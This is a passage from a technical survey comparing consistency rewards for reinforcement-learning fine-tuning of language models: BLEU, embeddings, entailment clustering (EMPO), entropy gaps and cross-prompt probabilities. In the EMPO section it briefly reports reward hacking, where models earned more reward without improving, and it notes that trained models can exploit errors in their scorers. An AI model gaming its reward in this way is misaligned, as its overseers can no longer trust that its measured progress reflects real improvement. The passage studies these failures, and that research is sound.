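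Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested SimCSE, but in a version trained without the entailment data. They gave 13 encoders questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and SimCSE did so 51% of the time on the main set. Guessing would give 50%. This test is harder than comparing two answers with each other, because the encoder has to represent that 20% is more than 15%.

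The gains Wieting and colleagues measured on numbers are consistent with these results. Their reward compared each output with a correct reference, so even a slight preference for matching numbers favoured the right one. In a vote among the model's own answers, the same preference favours the most common number, even if it is wrong.

Wrong names seem to be easier to detect. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports on single-word changes to several hundred German and French sentences. Replacing a name lowered the similarity more than replacing any other kind of word, with every encoder tested. An embedding reward should therefore fall more when "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" than when "three" replaces "two".

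#### Word order and long texts

Sentences that share nearly all their words are difficult for encoders even if no number or negation is involved. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) tested five popular encoders on such pairs, and none could separate the pairs that had the same meaning from those that didn't. An encoder that only averages word vectors, like the one in SimiLe, can't distinguish sentences that differ only in word order. It gives "the bank owes the customer" and "the customer owes the bank" a cosine of exactly 1.

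Errors also become harder to detect as answers get longer. Suppose an encoder averages L word vectors that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two texts that differ in one word share L − 1 vectors, so their cosine is (L − 1)/L, which is 0.83 for six words and 0.98 for fifty. In practice, the vectors for "two" and "three" point in similar directions, so swapping one for the other would give an even higher cosine. BLEU-2 also becomes less sensitive to a one-word error as answers get longer.

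More sophisticated encoders can behave similarly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants, which says that additional funding may be available. With the SONAR encoder, the original sentence and a version with "not" added had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A small edit that did not negate the sentence gave a lower similarity, 0.96. The summaries in the semantic voting paper are about 50 words long, and the paper suggests cross-encoders as a possible improvement for longer texts.

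#### Thresholds and recalibration

A common adjustment is to ignore similarity below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward that does this when comparing each output with a reference. If s is the cosine similarity and τ now stands for the threshold, the reward is 0 when s is at or below τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when s is above it.

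With a threshold of 0.8, the first encoder's score for the polar bear paraphrase would change from 0.82 to 0.1, and its score for the negation from 0.94 to 0.7. GRPO would calculate the same advantages as before, even though the gap between the scores is much larger. A threshold high enough to exclude the negation would also exclude the paraphrase.

A threshold chosen for one encoder also needs adjusting before it is used with another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, points out that each encoder's scores fall in their own narrow range, so the same threshold may accept most pairs with one encoder and few with another. Tacheny converts each encoder's cosines to a scale based on human ratings, which makes thresholds comparable. However, the conversion never reverses the order of two pairs, so the polar bear negation would still rank ahead of the paraphrase.

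Changing that order requires giving some of the vector's dimensions more weight than others. Cao did this for negation and reports a significant improvement without retraining the encoders. Reweighting helped much less with quantities. When Opitz and Michail fitted new weights to their measurement phrases, the share of pairs in the right order rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

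## Entailment as the test of agreement: EMPO

A sentence and its negation can have almost the same embedding, but an entailment classifier has a separate label, "contradiction", for such pairs. Because the classifier outputs a label instead of a similarity score, a program can use it to sort a model's answers into groups with the same meaning. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), a training method from April 2025, gives an answer a higher reward the larger its group is.

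### Sorting answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) developed the sorting procedure in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. Two answers count as equivalent if an entailment classifier finds that each entails the other. Their classifier, a version of the language encoder DeBERTa, reads each answer together with the question, because an answer such as "two years" is not a complete claim without it.

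Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about the two-year warranty:

- "The warranty ends after two years", "It lasts two years", "Two years", "It's a two-year warranty" and "Cover lasts for twenty-four months"
- "The warranty ends after three years" and "Three years"
- "One year"

The program takes the answers one at a time. The first starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two are equivalent. An answer that matches none starts a new cluster. In the order listed, this takes 9 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28.

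The result is three clusters with five, two and one answers. If p is a cluster's share of the answers, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the clusters. Here the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and with natural logarithms the three terms are 0.294, 0.347 and 0.260, which add up to 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all eight answers meant the same thing and 2.08 if they all meant different things. Kuhn and colleagues weighted each answer by its probability under the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that simply counting answers works about as well, and EMPO does the same.

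Semantic entropy predicts errors fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy based on wording. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, the answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings for questions the model got right and 3.9 for those it got wrong.

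### The EMPO reward

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, turned this measure of uncertainty into a training method. (This is not the Zhang team behind BERTScore.) The model samples a group of G answers to one question, and the reward for each answer is its cluster's share of the group:

rᵢ = (number of answers in the cluster of answer i) / G

GRPO then calculates the advantages as usual. For the warranty answers, the mean reward is 0.469 and the standard deviation is 0.205.

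| Meaning | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| Three years | 2 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| One year | 1 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

All five correct answers get the same reward, including "Cover lasts for twenty-four months", which shares hardly any words with the others. Rewording an answer doesn't lower its reward as long as the classifier classifies the meaning as the same.

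GRPO can still narrow the wording somewhat. If three of the five correct answers used one sentence and two used another, all five would have the same advantage, but training would reinforce the first sentence three times and the second twice. This narrowing stops once all the answers have the same meaning, because every advantage is then 0. Under a BLEU reward, it continues until the answers also have the same wording.

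The mean reward equals Σp², the chance that two answers drawn from the group with replacement have the same meaning. The same expression described the pull towards a single wording under BLEU, but here p is the share of answers with a given meaning. EMPO raises this chance directly, which lowers the entropy.

#### Leaving out some questions

EMPO skips questions whose entropy is above an upper limit or below a lower one. The upper limit removes questions on which the model is mostly guessing. If only two of twelve answers agree and the other ten all differ, the two may agree by coincidence, but without the limit each would get an advantage of +2.24.

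The lower limit preserves some variety and makes it harder for the model to earn reward without improving. If eleven of twelve answers agree, the remaining one gets an advantage of −3.32, which pushes the model very strongly away from an answer that may be the only correct one. Skipping such a question avoids this.

However, the entropy of a small group is only a rough estimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that ten samples usually give too low a value because they miss the rarer meanings. Some questions will therefore fall below the lower limit only because the sample missed a meaning. If that meaning is the correct one, EMPO cannot reinforce it.

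### When the majority is wrong

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates semantic entropy with four answers to a question about Canada's capital: "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The answers form clusters of two, one and one, so the entropy is 1.04, and a detector would rightly flag them as unreliable. EMPO would give the two Toronto answers a reward of 0.5 and the others 0.25. After normalization, the advantages would be +1 for the Toronto answers and −1 for the others, so training would make "Toronto" more likely, although the capital is Ottawa.

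A perfect entailment classifier would not help, because all the answers are already sorted correctly. The upper entropy limit might exclude this question, but it would not exclude one on which most answers make the same mistake. Training would make that mistake more consistent. Farquhar and colleagues say that their detector does not catch consistent errors.

The link between low entropy and accuracy also supports EMPO only indirectly. The link is that a model tends to be right on questions where its answers agree. EMPO compares answers to the same question, so it depends on the largest cluster being right more often than the smaller ones. The two patterns usually occur together, but a detector can work well on questions where the largest cluster is wrong, as in the Canadian example, and those are the questions where the reward does harm.

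### What EMPO achieved

#### Free-form questions

In an early version of the EMPO paper, Zhang and colleagues used the classifier DeBERTa to compare answers to free-form questions. The model being trained reasoned step by step and put a brief final answer in a box, and DeBERTa compared only the boxed answers. They trained the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on 500 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models collapsed without a KL penalty, so they set its weight, β, to 0.02.

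On TruthfulQA questions left out of training, a judging model rated 97.3% of the 7B model's answers truthful, up from 87.2%. This is encouraging because an agreement reward could entrench misconceptions, though a model that starts at 87% usually has a correct majority of answers to reinforce. A model can also become more truthful by claiming less, which is why TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately.

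A later version of the paper turns to harder questions, whose answers may be numbers, matrices, sentences or lines of code. Zhang and colleagues report that DeBERTa grouped these answers poorly and that reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task, was frequent during training. They replaced DeBERTa with General-Verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that another group had trained to check answers. They give it the question and two answers from the model being trained, one labelled as the correct answer and the other as a student's, and have it judge whether the two are equivalent.

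The paper still describes this as a test of mutual implication, but the published code runs the check only once, in one direction. The later results therefore show what happens when a language model judges equivalence. The only evidence on using an entailment classifier as the reward is the TruthfulQA result and the report that the classifier failed on more varied answers.

The researchers used General-Verifier to train pretrained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Reasoning, sampling 12 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for EMPO, for GRPO trained with the correct answers, and for the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt.

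| Test | Model size | Untrained | Five examples | GRPO, correct answers | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| GPQA | 3B | 11.2 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GPQA | 7B | 15.9 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 28.8 |
| GPQA | 14B | 30.6 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

EMPO comes close to GRPO in accuracy at two of the three model sizes, which is impressive because its reward never uses a correct answer. However, much of the gain over the untrained models comes from learning how to respond. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, showing the untrained 7B model five examples raises its score by almost 15 points, and EMPO adds another 3. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained 3B model scored 11.2% because it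 often failed to give a usable answer, and EMPO raised this to 20.6%, which is still below guessing.

The method also depends slightly on correct answers, despite being described as "fully unsupervised". The researchers kept only the Natural Reasoning questions with a short reference answer, which makes answers easier to compare but excludes questions that call for an explanation. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they do not show whether the trained model's free-form answers agree with each other.

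#### Mathematics

For mathematics, EMPO uses a program instead of entailment to extract the final answer from each solution by pattern matching and check whether two answers are mathematically equal. The mathematics results therefore test majority agreement when answers are grouped with almost no errors.

After training with EMPO on 20,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five tests rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO, which used the correct answers. EMPO's lead comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 65.0% and GRPO scored 57.5%, a difference of three problems out of 40. On the 1.5B model, the two methods tied at about 42%. In the version Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, the 7B model's average shows a similar gain, from 33.7% to 51.6%.

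If the untrained 7B model gets dozens of attempts at each problem, it finds a correct solution about as often as the trained one. The researchers conclude that training mainly makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. One would expect this from a reward for agreement, which adds no information about what is correct.

The model's answers must also agree to some extent before training. Pretrained Llama 3 models gave such inconsistent answers that training failed to converge. EMPO raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average from 20.8% to 26.3%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO on correct answers.

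### How well entailment tracks meaning

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 pairs of short answers each from TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversations about a text. DeBERTa correctly classified 92.7% of the TriviaQA pairs and about 95% of the CoQA pairs. When they raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the source text, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 61%.

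That drop matters because training with a reward changes the answers that the classifier has to judge. If the classifier wrongly treats some odd kind of answer as equivalent, the model is rewarded for producing more of it. A classifier that is accurate on the model's answers before training may therefore become less accurate later. EMPO's reward hacking with DeBERTa may have begun this way, though the EMPO paper does not describe what the model learned to do.

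McCabe and colleagues compared entailment with other ways of grouping answers. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions of the kind "Name a continent on Earth", which have several correct answers. They kept 131 of these and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one 100 times. A person then sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers used three measures to compare each method's clusters with that person's:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers on which the method and the person agree about whether the two belong together.
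- The Fowlkes–Mallows index combines two shares: of the pairs that the method puts together, how many the person also put together, and the reverse. It is the square root of their product.
- Normalised mutual information measures how well an answer's cluster in one grouping predicts its cluster in the other, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfectly.

Suppose a classifier sorts the eight warranty answers correctly except that it puts "twenty-four months" in a cluster of its own. It gets 4 of the 28 pairs wrong, so pairwise agreement is 0.86. The 7 pairs it puts together are all right, but it should have put 11 together, so the Fowlkes–Mallows index is √(7/7 × 7/11), or 0.80. Normalised mutual information is 0.85.

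The next table gives the results for questions where the model's answers differed in meaning. The embedding methods group answers whose vectors lie close together, and a threshold sets how close they must be, but HDBSCAN, which semantic voting uses, has no fixed threshold.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
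| Entailment judged by DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, strictest threshold | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, loosest threshold | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Entailment and the best embedding method perform too similarly to say which is better. But embeddings do well only with the right threshold, and finding it takes answers that a person has already sorted, whereas entailment needs no such setting.

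The test also suits embeddings. Its answers are short, and those that differ in meaning mostly contain different names, such as "Africa" and "Asia", which encoders distinguish fairly well. It contains few of the negations and changed numbers that embeddings tend to miss, so entailment might have a larger lead on the answers a bank cares about. Because only one person sorted the answers, we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed, so it is hard to judge how good a pairwise agreement of 0.85 is.

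An error that barely affects these measures can still harm training when it affects the reward. If the classifier puts "twenty-four months" in its own cluster, that answer's reward falls from 0.625 to 0.125 and its advantage is −1.35. The two "three years" answers get −0.58, so the wrong answer ranks above the reworded correct one, as it did with BLEU. BLEU makes this mistake with every unusual wording, whereas a good classifier makes it only occasionally. But a classifier's errors are systematic too, and if it always fails to match months with years, training will steadily remove the answers in months.

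### Answers that agree only in part

Under mutual entailment, an answer with an extra detail counts as a different answer. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service once as 1998 and twice as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate clusters and flagged the model as uncertain. The reference answer gave only the year, and the researchers think the difference is probably irrelevant here.

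Using this test as a reward reinforces whichever level of detail is more common. If five of eight answers gave only the year and three gave the full date, the year-only answers would get an advantage of +0.77 and the full-date answers −1.29, so training would make the more informative answer rarer. Similarly, if most of the bank assistant's answers left out the important condition that the balance must be zero before an account can close, the answers that included it would be penalised. If most answers included it, the same reward would teach the model to mention it every time.

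For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, mainly because DeBERTa missed too many real matches. Two answers count as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" together. But a third answer, "5 October 1998", would also match "1998" while contradicting "1 October 1998", so the clusters depend on the order in which the program takes the answers.

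| Order | Clusters | Rewards, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October, 5 October | one cluster of three | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 October, 1998, 5 October | {1 October, 1998} and {5 October} | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |
| 5 October, 1998, 1 October | {5 October, 1998} and {1 October} | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |

Both dates are compatible with "1998", but they contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the program compares each date only with the year and doesn't detect the contradiction. If a date comes first, the program groups the year with it, and the other date loses reward. The order of the two dates alone then determines which one training favours.

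With strict mutual entailment, a classifier that made no mistakes would produce the same clusters whatever order the answers were sorted in. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier does make mistakes, so the clusters may depend on the order, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice. Shuffling the answers before each sorting would at least stop the same kind of answer from benefiting every time.

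#### Long answers

The difficulty grows with length, because two explanations can agree on the main point and still differ in many details. Suppose there are five optional details, and each answer includes each one independently with a probability of 0.8. Two answers entail each other only if they include the same details, which has a probability of (0.8² + 0.2²)⁵, or 0.15. With ten details it is 0.02. Almost every answer would then form its own cluster and nearly all the rewards would be equal, so strict mutual entailment would give as little signal on long answers as exact match does.

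Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking biographies into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The program then clusters those answers with the original claim. On 150 claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

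Using this as a reward would take a lot of compute. A biography contains about seven claims, so checking one biography takes nearly 130 extra answers, and Con-RAG's 24 rollouts per question would need about 3,000. It would take less compute to split each answer into claims and reward it for the share of its claims that another answer entails. An answer with an extra detail would then lose a little reward instead of all of it.

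### Entailment across paraphrased questions

EMPO compares answers given to the same wording of a question, so its results don't show whether a model becomes more consistent when someone rewords the question. Farquhar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that semantic entropy could be extended to rephrased questions, and the first version of the Con-RAG paper left an entailment reward for future work. No published study appears to have used mutual entailment to reward agreement across paraphrases, or to have compared such a reward directly with BLEU.

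Recent work uses entailment grouping and reinforcement learning separately. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false answers, groups answers that entail each other, but only to measure uncertainty. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that paraphrases questions. The reward is higher when a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning but leads another model to contradict the correct answer. A language model scores the contradiction as 0, 1 or 2. Such paraphrases could make consistency training harder and more useful, but the method itself doesn't make answers more consistent.

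Adding entailment to Con-RAG would be simple. The group similarity reward would replace BLEU with a score of 1 if two rollouts entail each other and 0 if they don't. This should remove most of the penalty for rewording short answers. Long answers would need partial credit, and the benefit for them is harder to predict, since replacing BLEU with BERTScore made little difference to information consistency.

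The extra computation seems manageable. With six paraphrases and four rollouts each, comparing every pair of rollouts from different paraphrases takes 240 comparisons, or 480 runs of the classifier. Sorting the 24 rollouts into clusters takes at most 66 comparisons, or 132 runs, if they have no more than three meanings. Con-RAG's random sample of 72 comparisons would take slightly more, at 144 runs. Kuhn and colleagues report that one comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model, but their largest model had 30 billion parameters, while Con-RAG's have three and eight billion. In the EMPO experiments, which used the larger General-Verifier to compare answers, training on free-form questions took 5% to 18% longer than GRPO training that rewarded correct answers.

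## Rewards for consistency that do not compare wording: entropy gaps and cross-prompt probabilities

BLEU, embeddings and entailment classifiers all compare the text of different answers, but two recent methods reward consistency without doing so. One rewards answers to equivalent prompts for containing similar amounts of information. The other rewards an answer if the model would also be likely to give it when the question is worded differently.

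### Rewarding equal amounts of information

A model might give a man detailed investment advice and a woman only a few general remarks. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta train a model to avoid such differences by rewarding it when its answers to equivalent prompts have similar entropy (*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025). They use the same formula as EMPO's semantic entropy, H = −Σ p log p, but p is each symbol's share of a single text instead of each meaning's share of several answers. Entropy is high if the text uses many symbols about equally often. The paper doesn't specify whether a symbol is a character or a word, and its scores of around 4.5 could fit either. If symbols are words, "the warranty ends after two years" has six symbols with a share of 1/6 each, so its entropy is log 6, or 1.79.

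The reward has two parts:

helpfulness = (H − lowest H) / (highest H − lowest H)

stability = 1 − average gap / largest gap

The lowest and highest H come from the same group or batch of answers. A gap is the difference in entropy between the answers to two versions of a prompt. The total reward is α × helpfulness + β × stability, where α and β add up to 1 (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Without the helpfulness part, a model could get the full reward by making every answer equally short.

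The stability formula gives a single score for a whole set of prompt pairs. If every rollout in a GRPO group received that same score, it would not affect the advantages. The stability part can therefore guide training only if scores differ between rollouts, for example with one score for each pair of answers.

#### The experiment

The prompts in each pair differ only in the gender of the person asking. For example, "What colleges should I choose for a Master's in AI" is followed by either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". The pairs come from *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers. They collected real questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora and wrote a male and a female version of each.

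The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for 250 steps on questions about jobs and investments. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Each batch contained the two versions of a question and three answers to each version. The model answered every prompt in a new conversation, without retrieved documents.

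The first three rows of the table are the paper's averages for each category. The last two summarise its separate results for 25 job questions and 26 investment questions.

| | Jobs, before | Jobs, after | Investments, before | Investments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, male version | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Mean entropy, female version | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
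| Average gap per question | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Questions with a significant gap | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The category averages moved closer together in both cases. Neither difference was statistically significant before training, though the paper describes them as significant.

The results for individual questions are weaker still. The whole reduction in the average gap comes from four questions that had unusually large gaps at the start, three about jobs and one about investments. For the remaining questions, the average gap went from 0.013 before training to 0.014 afterwards for jobs and stayed at 0.030 for investments. Very large gaps also tend to shrink in a second test even without training, because some of them are partly due to chance.

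Of the 51 questions, three had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three. One of the gaps before training, on a question from someone with nearly 17 years in the public sector, was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0005), and it almost disappeared after training.

#### Equal entropy with different advice

Two answers can have the same entropy and recommend opposite things. The next table counts words as symbols.

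| First answer | Second answer | Gap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the warranty ends after two years | cover lasts for twenty-four months | 0.18 | Yes |
| the warranty ends after two years | the warranty ends after three years | 0 | No |
| put your savings into bonds and avoid shares | put your savings into shares and avoid bonds | 0 | No |

The two pieces of investment advice contain exactly the same words, so their entropy is identical whether the symbols are words or characters. In the warranty example, the entropy gap fails in the same way as BLEU, penalising the correct rewording and giving the wrong answer full marks for stability. Any six different words would get full marks, including "please contact your local branch today".

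Longer texts have the same problem, because ordinary English prose on different subjects has similar entropy. Before training, the model's answers to the male version of a question about starting digital art had a mean entropy of 4.650, and its answers to the female version of a question about earning $120,000 to $150,000 had a mean of 4.649. For 23 of the 25 job questions, the answers to the male and female versions of the same question differed more in entropy than these two unrelated sets did.

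The paper's evaluation also measures only entropy, so it wouldn't detect such differences in content. Prabhune and colleagues say that the trained model gave the boy and the girl similar college recommendations, but they don't report a measure of that similarity. They acknowledge that entropy may miss aspects of consistency that users care about, and suggest measuring semantic similarity and factual overlap in future work.

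Their earlier study found no significant difference between the answers for men and women in any category on metrics such as entropy, but when ChatGPT-4o judged the answers, it found substantial differences on most individual questions, some in men's favour and some in women's. Repeating that judgement on the trained model would therefore have been a much better test. The earlier study also tried a remedy that needs no training, in which a model merges its answers to the male and female versions of a question. In 78% of cases, the merged answer contained more information than either original.

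The entropy gap can still detect an answer that is much shorter or more repetitive than its counterpart, such as a one-sentence refusal, which has few different words and therefore low word entropy. The entropy gap also allows differences that BLEU would penalise, such as mentioning scholarships for women only to a girl. But this tolerance is a serious fault for a bank that wants every customer to receive the same procedure.

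### Scoring an answer under other wordings of the question

*CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities as the reward (CPC stands for cross-prompt consensus). The model answers several paraphrases of a prompt, then scores each answer by its probability as a reply to the other paraphrases. Suppose a customer writes "shut down my savings account" and the model explains how to freeze the account. That explanation would be an unlikely reply to the paraphrase "close my savings account", so it would get a low reward.

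The scoring uses teacher forcing. Normally, a model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Under teacher forcing, a program supplies the prompt and a finished answer, and the model calculates the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

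*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) gives a common version of the score, which averages over the answer's |a| tokens:

score(a | x) = 1/|a| × Σ log p(aₜ | x, earlier tokens of a)

Here x is the prompt and aₜ is the answer's t-th token. Averaging the score over the other paraphrases produces a simple consensus reward. For answer j to paraphrase i, out of n paraphrases, it is

rᵢⱼ = 1/(n − 1) × Σ score(oᵢⱼ | xᵤ),

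where the sum runs over every paraphrase u other than i. Con-RAG's group similarity reward has the same structure, but it compares each answer with other answers, whereas this reward compares it with other prompts.

CPC-GRPO leaves the prompt that produced an answer out of that answer's reward. An answer is usually fairly probable under the prompt it was sampled from, so including that prompt would favour answers that suit only one phrasing. Kim and Kang's experiments confirm that this choice matters.

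CPC-GRPO's update also differs from Con-RAG's in that it pairs each answer with all the paraphrases and applies that answer's advantage to every pair. In the Con-RAG example about the savings account, the model learned nothing from wording 4 because its two answers received the same reward. With CPC-GRPO, a "phone" answer to wording 1 can also serve as a training example for wording 4.

#### Results

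Kim and Kang tested the method on LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They report strong gains on RobustAlpacaEval, a set of instructions that resemble the training prompts and each come in several wordings. They also used three tests unlike the training data, OpenBookQA (science questions), AQuA (algebra problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The average score across these matched or beat the averages for the models before this training and for other training methods that don't need correct answers.

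These three tests show that the method can improve consistency training without lowering average performance on other abilities, although an average can hide a decline on one test. They don't measure whether answers to differently worded prompts agree. Kim and Kang also found that answers with higher rewards tended to be better, which supports using the reward for general instructions as well as for questions with one correct answer.

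### Whether probability avoids the surface-form problem

A model assigns probability to exact sequences of tokens, so wording still affects the score even though nothing compares the words of two answers. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe how different ways of saying the same thing compete for a limited amount of probability. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name.

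The same thing can happen in the warranty example. Suppose that under every other paraphrase, the model gives these probabilities to three rollouts:

- "the warranty ends after two years": 0.30
- "the warranty ends after three years": 0.10
- "cover lasts for twenty-four months": 0.01

After "the warranty ends after", the model gives the correct period, "two", a probability of 0.75 and "three" a probability of 0.25. But the third answer has a low total probability because its opening is unusual. The table compares the advantages from BLEU-2 with those from three rewards that use probabilities.

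| Rollout | BLEU-2 | Total log-probability | Average per token | Adjusted for rare wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Twenty-four months | −1.36 | −1.34 | −1.30 | 0.71 |
| Three years | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −1.41 |

With the total log-probability as the reward, the advantages are almost the same as with BLEU. Training would make the wrong answer more likely and the reworded correct one less likely.

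Averaging over tokens changes little, assuming the first two answers have six tokens each and the third has seven. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses the average because it reduces the built-in advantage of short answers, but a rare phrase still has a low average.

The last column uses a correction that Holtzman and colleagues designed for multiple-choice questions. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a general prompt, such as "the answer is:". This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so a phrase that is rare everywhere isn't penalized for being rare. Suppose the three answers listed above have probabilities of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.0001, in that order, after the general prompt. The ratios are then 100, 50 and 100. Using their logarithms as rewards gives the same advantages as a perfect judge of meaning.

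The correction raises accuracy on some tests and lowers it on others. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%, while averaging over tokens lowered it to 57.4%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging raised it to 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues used these scores to choose between fixed options. The correction might work less well as a reward, because a model trained on such a score could learn to exploit the score's errors.

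Competition between wordings doesn't always change which option a model prefers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it can't when the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the remaining 0.2 is smaller than the gap of 0.4, so the preference can't change. Long explanations almost never meet this condition, because any particular fifty-word answer has a tiny probability and other strings have nearly all the rest.

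#### Where probability does better than BLEU

A reward that uses probabilities can penalise a wrong number heavily if the model gives the right one a much higher probability. BLEU-2 deducts the same amount for changing "two" to "three" whatever their probabilities. Suppose instead that the model gave "two" a probability of 0.99 and "three" 0.01. The probabilities of the three answers would become 0.396, 0.004 and 0.01, and their advantages 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. The wrong answer now correctly ranks last, although training would still make the reworded one less likely.

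Training also narrows the wording, as it does with BLEU. Suppose a model uses wording i with probability pᵢ for every paraphrase, and its reward is the total log-probability. The expected reward is then Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the negative of the entropy of its wordings. This is −1.39 for four equally likely wordings and reaches its maximum of 0 when the model uses only one.

Human ratings suggest that probability is a rather indirect measure of consistency. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) asked people how consistent a response was with other responses to the same prompt. Scores calculated from the model's probabilities matched their ratings less well than a measure based on sentence embeddings. A combination of several probability scores, used to rate whole prompts, matched people's views about as well as existing measures did and needed only one response per prompt. The study did not test CPC-GRPO's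 reward, which may do better because it scores answers under several wordings of the prompt.

A direct test would be to reword answers without changing their meaning and measure how far the reward falls. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) contains suitable reworded answers, though they were made for a different kind of reward. GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in 200 pairs to share as few words as possible with the originals. The researchers checked 40 of the rewritten answers by hand and found that 39 had kept their meaning.

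### Costs and weaknesses

Neither reward needs a second model or correct answers, but both need sets of equivalent prompts. The entropy gap needs only two versions of each question and takes almost no computation. With six paraphrases and four answers to each, the cross-prompt reward takes 24 × 5 = 120 passes through the model, because it scores every answer under the five other paraphrases. Teacher forcing processes all of an answer's tokens at once, so each pass is much faster than generating the answer. CPC-GRPO can also train on only the beginning of each answer, which saves computation but weakens the signal. An omitted condition or a wrong number near the end would then not affect the reward.

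| | Entropy gap | Cross-prompt probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Counting symbols | One pass per answer for each other paraphrase |
| Can reward | Different advice with similar entropy | Mistakes the model makes for every wording, and stock replies |
| Can penalise | Correct answers that are shorter or more repetitive | Correct answers in unusual wording |

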